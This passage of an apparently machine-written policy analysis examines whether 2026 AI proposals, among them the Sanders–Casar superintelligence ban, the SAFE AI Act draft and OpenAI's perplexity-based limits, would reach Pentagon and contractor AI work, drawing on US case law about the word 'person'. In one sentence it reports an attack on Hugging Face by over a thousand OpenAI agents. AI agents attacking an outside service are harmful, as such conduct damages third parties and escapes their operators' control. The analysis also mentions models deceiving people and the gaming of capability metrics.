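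Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, lists new ways of checking compliance among the open questions for a pause in *Pause World*, along with whether the world needs a central research body like CERN. She would welcome even a treaty between only the United States and China as a start.

Leaving open whether military programs are covered is harder to defend in a detailed scheme than in a petition. Al Ramiah and colleagues list photomasks, specialty gases and wafer-bonding machines that governments should track, but they don't address military data centers. The omission matters for their licensing system because engineers would have to decide whose signature a chip accepts before they built it. If they gave the key to each national government, a later treaty that covered armies would require replacing the keys, or perhaps the chips.

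## US bills and company proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill, now before Congress, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It is affected by American courts' version of the rule that kept England's smoking ban out of state prisons.

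### What the Sanders–Casar bill forbids

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), sets a lower bar by including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match" would extend the definition to AGI. The sponsors released the summary before the bill's text, so press reports on the text are the better guide where the two differ.

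The bill also bans systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and deployment includes internal use. The bill defines one as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

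Armed forces would want several of these abilities. The sponsors think that today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies have already built. If the bill applied to the Pentagon, it could therefore take away models that the MIRI draft would let the Pentagon keep.

Cappelletti reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Once the new department issued its rules, firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A classified model might never be deployed publicly, so the approval step might not apply to it even if the rest of the bill did.

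The sponsors had companies in mind. Senator Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement also cited the attack on Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents. But the bill would also require the AI department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, and a Chinese negotiator would first ask whether the American ban applied to the Pentagon.

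### Is the Pentagon a "person"?

In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a federal agency was not a "person" under a 2011 patent law. The law let "a person" other than a patent's owner ask the Patent Office to cancel certain patents in a special proceeding. Return Mail owned a patent on a way of processing undeliverable letters and sued the Postal Service for using it without permission. The Postal Service challenged the patent through this proceeding and won, but the Supreme Court reversed that result because the agency had no right to start the proceeding.

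The 2011 law didn't define "person", so the majority turned to the Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for federal statutes. Its definition lists individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies, but not governments. That matches ordinary usage, which courts presume Congress follows unless a law's text or context shows otherwise. The Postal Service argued that other parts of patent law use "person" to include the government, but the majority found that usage too inconsistent to overcome the presumption. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the proceeding was meant to remove bad patents, which it does equally well whoever requests it.

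If the Sanders–Casar bill leaves "person" undefined, the Pentagon's lawyers would start from the same presumption that the word excludes the government. Their opponents could point to the ban on funding, since governments are among the largest funders of research. They could also argue from the bill's purpose, as Breyer did, that a ban meant to save humanity makes little sense if it exempts the best-funded developer. But the nuclear weapons trait helps the Pentagon. Certain federal laboratories have the job of designing nuclear weapons, and a court would hesitate to find that Congress had restricted that work by using a word that normally excludes the government. In *Wilson v. Omaha Indian Tribe* (1979), the Supreme Court also indicated that the presumption is stronger when a law imposes a burden than when it confers a benefit.

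The sponsors' summary uses a broader phrase, "no person or entity". A federal agency is an entity in ordinary speech, so if the bill contains those words, they would strengthen the argument that it covers the Pentagon, but not settle the question.

The presumption doesn't always protect the people who work for the government. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), prosecutors argued that federal agents were exempt from a law that said "no person" could intercept and disclose telephone calls without the sender's permission. The Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that general words may exclude officials when a law would otherwise take away an established government power or produce an absurdity, such as a speeding ticket for the driver of a fire engine, but it found that wiretapping by federal agents fit neither exception. A law that applies to any "person" might therefore cover an engineer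 on the Pentagon's staff even if it doesn't cover the Pentagon.

The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute that engineer, and it has interpreted criminal law in the military's favor before. In 2010 its lawyers concluded that a law against Americans killing other Americans abroad did not forbid a military strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda. They reasoned that the law implicitly allowed killings under proper public authority. A president could ask for a similar opinion on a military training run. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That view would give him little reason to apply an ambiguous ban to his own armed forces.

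Unless its definitions include federal agencies, the bill therefore belongs with the proposals that don't address government programs. The gap would come from how courts read a common word, whereas drafters explicitly wrote the European exemptions for defence.

### How Congress restrains its own agencies

Congress has written clearer bans on government research. A 1993 law provided that the Secretary of Energy could not "conduct, or provide for the conduct of," research that could lead to the production of a new low-yield nuclear weapon. That wording covered both federal staff and contractors, and because it named the secretary, the ban did not depend on whether a government official counted as a "person." Congress repealed the law ten years later at the request of the George W. Bush administration.

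Recent bills on military AI also name the Defense Department but mostly concern how it uses AI. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, one Senate bill would bar the department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon or to track people in the United States without an individualized legal basis. It also urges the department to adopt AI aggressively. The Senate's draft defense authorization bill contains similar limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

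A draft bill from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) comes closer to the concerns behind a halt. It defines "Department" as the Department of Defense and lists deceptive behavior and automated research toward more powerful AI among incidents involving frontier models. Such behavior counts as an incident if nobody had already disclosed it to the department. The Pentagon would learn more about the models it buys, but disclosure would not limit what it may train.

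Another Senate bill, from 2025, would have the Energy Department develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. If the government took over a company's project, a ban that applied only to private persons might no longer cover it.

Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, avoids the problem with "person" by regulating buildings. Its main sentence, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, imposes a moratorium on "all new AI data center projects" until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. "All" ought to include military projects, but the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't by citing *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947). In that case, the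 Supreme Court held that a general limit on court orders in labor disputes did not restrict the government because Congress had not expressly said it did. The moratorium also would not affect data centers the Pentagon had already built.

When a law lists particular agencies, others may claim that it doesn't cover them. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Staff of the National Security Council continued the support, and a White House lawyer advised that the council was not covered. An AI ban would be harder to evade if it named the Pentagon as an example and applied to every department, agency and officer of the United States.

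### If the Pentagon trains the model

Suppose the defence ministry in the test case is the Pentagon and its own staff carry out the run. The finished model would probably have at least one precursor trait, since the sponsors think current models already do. If courts read "person" in the usual way, the Pentagon could still complete the model and keep it.

A contractor would face far more legal danger. A company is a "person" under the Dictionary Act, so it could not develop the model, or even possess it long enough to hand it over. Its best defence would be that the Pentagon had ordered the work. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), a marketing company's recruiting campaign for the Navy had sent text messages to people who allegedly had not agreed to receive them. The Navy was immune from suit under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, but the Supreme Court held that the company did not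 share that immunity if it had violated both the Act and the Navy's instructions. An AI contractor that had followed its instructions exactly would have a better argument, but it would still have to show that the Pentagon could validly authorize something Congress had forbidden the contractor to do. Few company directors would risk a prison sentence by relying on that argument.

The same distinction would produce odd results at the Energy Department's national laboratories, because outside organizations operate 16 of the 17. Triad National Security, a limited liability company, runs Los Alamos, where many American nuclear weapons were designed. A ban on what a "person" may do would apply more clearly to Los Alamos than to a computing center staffed by soldiers.

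The bill would also affect the Pentagon, because companies could no longer develop or deploy banned models for it. The Pentagon might respond by taking over copies already on its networks and training them with its own staff, which would move the work into an exempt program.

The sonar model has none of the precursor traits that Reason and Roll Call describe. The temporary pause could still stop it if the bill defines advanced AI by computation rather than by abilities.

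The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have a chance to change the wording. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. He thought some Republicans might support it. A shorter bill could settle whether the Pentagon is covered with a phrase such as "no person, including any department or agency of the United States", but it might then lose some of those Republican votes.

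### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act would slow AI development without banning it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, and government evaluators would work inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

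As Transformer describes them, these measures focus on companies. A limit on growth would apply to a model the Pentagon built itself only if the final definition of "developer" included federal agencies. A definition beginning "a person who" would raise the same problem as in *Return Mail*. A model that the government commissioned is easier to cover, because the contractor is a developer in any ordinary sense. At a classified site, evaluators would face the same obstacles as auditors under the conditional AI safety treaty.

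A limit on growth also needs a baseline. If the regulator compared each new model with the same developer's last one, a ministry training its first model would have no baseline. If the regulator used the best publicly known model, a secret program could make a series of large advances without raising the baseline. The power is also discretionary, so the government could restrain companies but not its own contractor.

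The ministry's run would probably be legal at first, since most of the measures would take 18 months to start. After that, the regulator would judge the contractor's model by its abilities and treat the amount of computation only as a clue. The sonar model might be far better at finding submarines than anything before it. That might or might not count as forbidden growth, depending on whether the regulator measured general ability or performance at particular tasks.

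### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the limits would change over time, and passing each one would require showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A military could share that view and still want a superintelligent system under the control of its chain of command.

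For a yardstick, they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word fragment a probability p₁, the one after that p₂, and so on for N fragments, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N].

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one tenth would score 10. Lower scores are better.

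One advantage of perplexity for secret work is that a ministry could report a single number without revealing the model or its training data. Other parties would need some assurance that the ministry had tested the right model and that the test passages had not been in the model's training data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought relying on it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

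Those measurement objections matter a great deal for military models. Suppose an army uses reinforcement learning to make a commercial model better at breaking into computer networks. The model may become much more dangerous without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would barely change. The sonar model doesn't predict text at all, so it has no perplexity score to limit.

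Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The ministry's run would therefore be large enough to train a frontier model if its engineers were as good as Anthropic's. If the ministry's engineers were much worse, they could use the same computation and stay below the agreed limit.

The agreement The Next Web describes is among laboratories, so it belongs with the proposals that do not address government and military programs. It might slow the companies that supply an army, but it would not bind the army itself.

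### What companies can promise about government work

A company can apply an agreed limit to everything it trains, including models it builds under classified contracts. If only one company refuses a contract, the Pentagon can go to a competitor, as it did after its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon would find it much harder to replace the leading laboratories if they all refused, because few other organizations have the staff to train a frontier model.

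However, joint refusals can break antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia paid them more. AI companies would be acting for safety rather than higher fees, but in 1978 the court rejected a safety argument from engineers whose professional association banned competitive bidding. Congress could exempt the companies, though it might not want to allow a boycott of the US military.

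Secrecy would also weaken the promise. A company working on a classified model might be unable to tell the other signatories that the model exists or show them its safeguards. Unless auditors with security clearances could confirm compliance, each company would have to trust that its competitors' military work stayed within the limit, even though a government contract would give those competitors money and cover for exceeding it.

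Governments can also override a company's refusal. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has long let presidents require American companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. Lawyers could dispute whether that power covers training a model the company considers unsafe, but a private agreement would not by itself excuse the company from a valid order. A company could instead require the Pentagon, by contract, not to train the delivered model further. If the Pentagon broke that promise, a court would usually award the company money rather than order the training to stop.

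In the test case, the ministry's own staff could carry out the run without breaking any promise, even if every major AI company had signed. The ministry might need to hire some of those companies' researchers, and no agreement among employers can keep people from taking a government job. A contractor could also accept the work unless it had signed, in which case it would have to refuse or show adequate safeguards before its model passed the limit.
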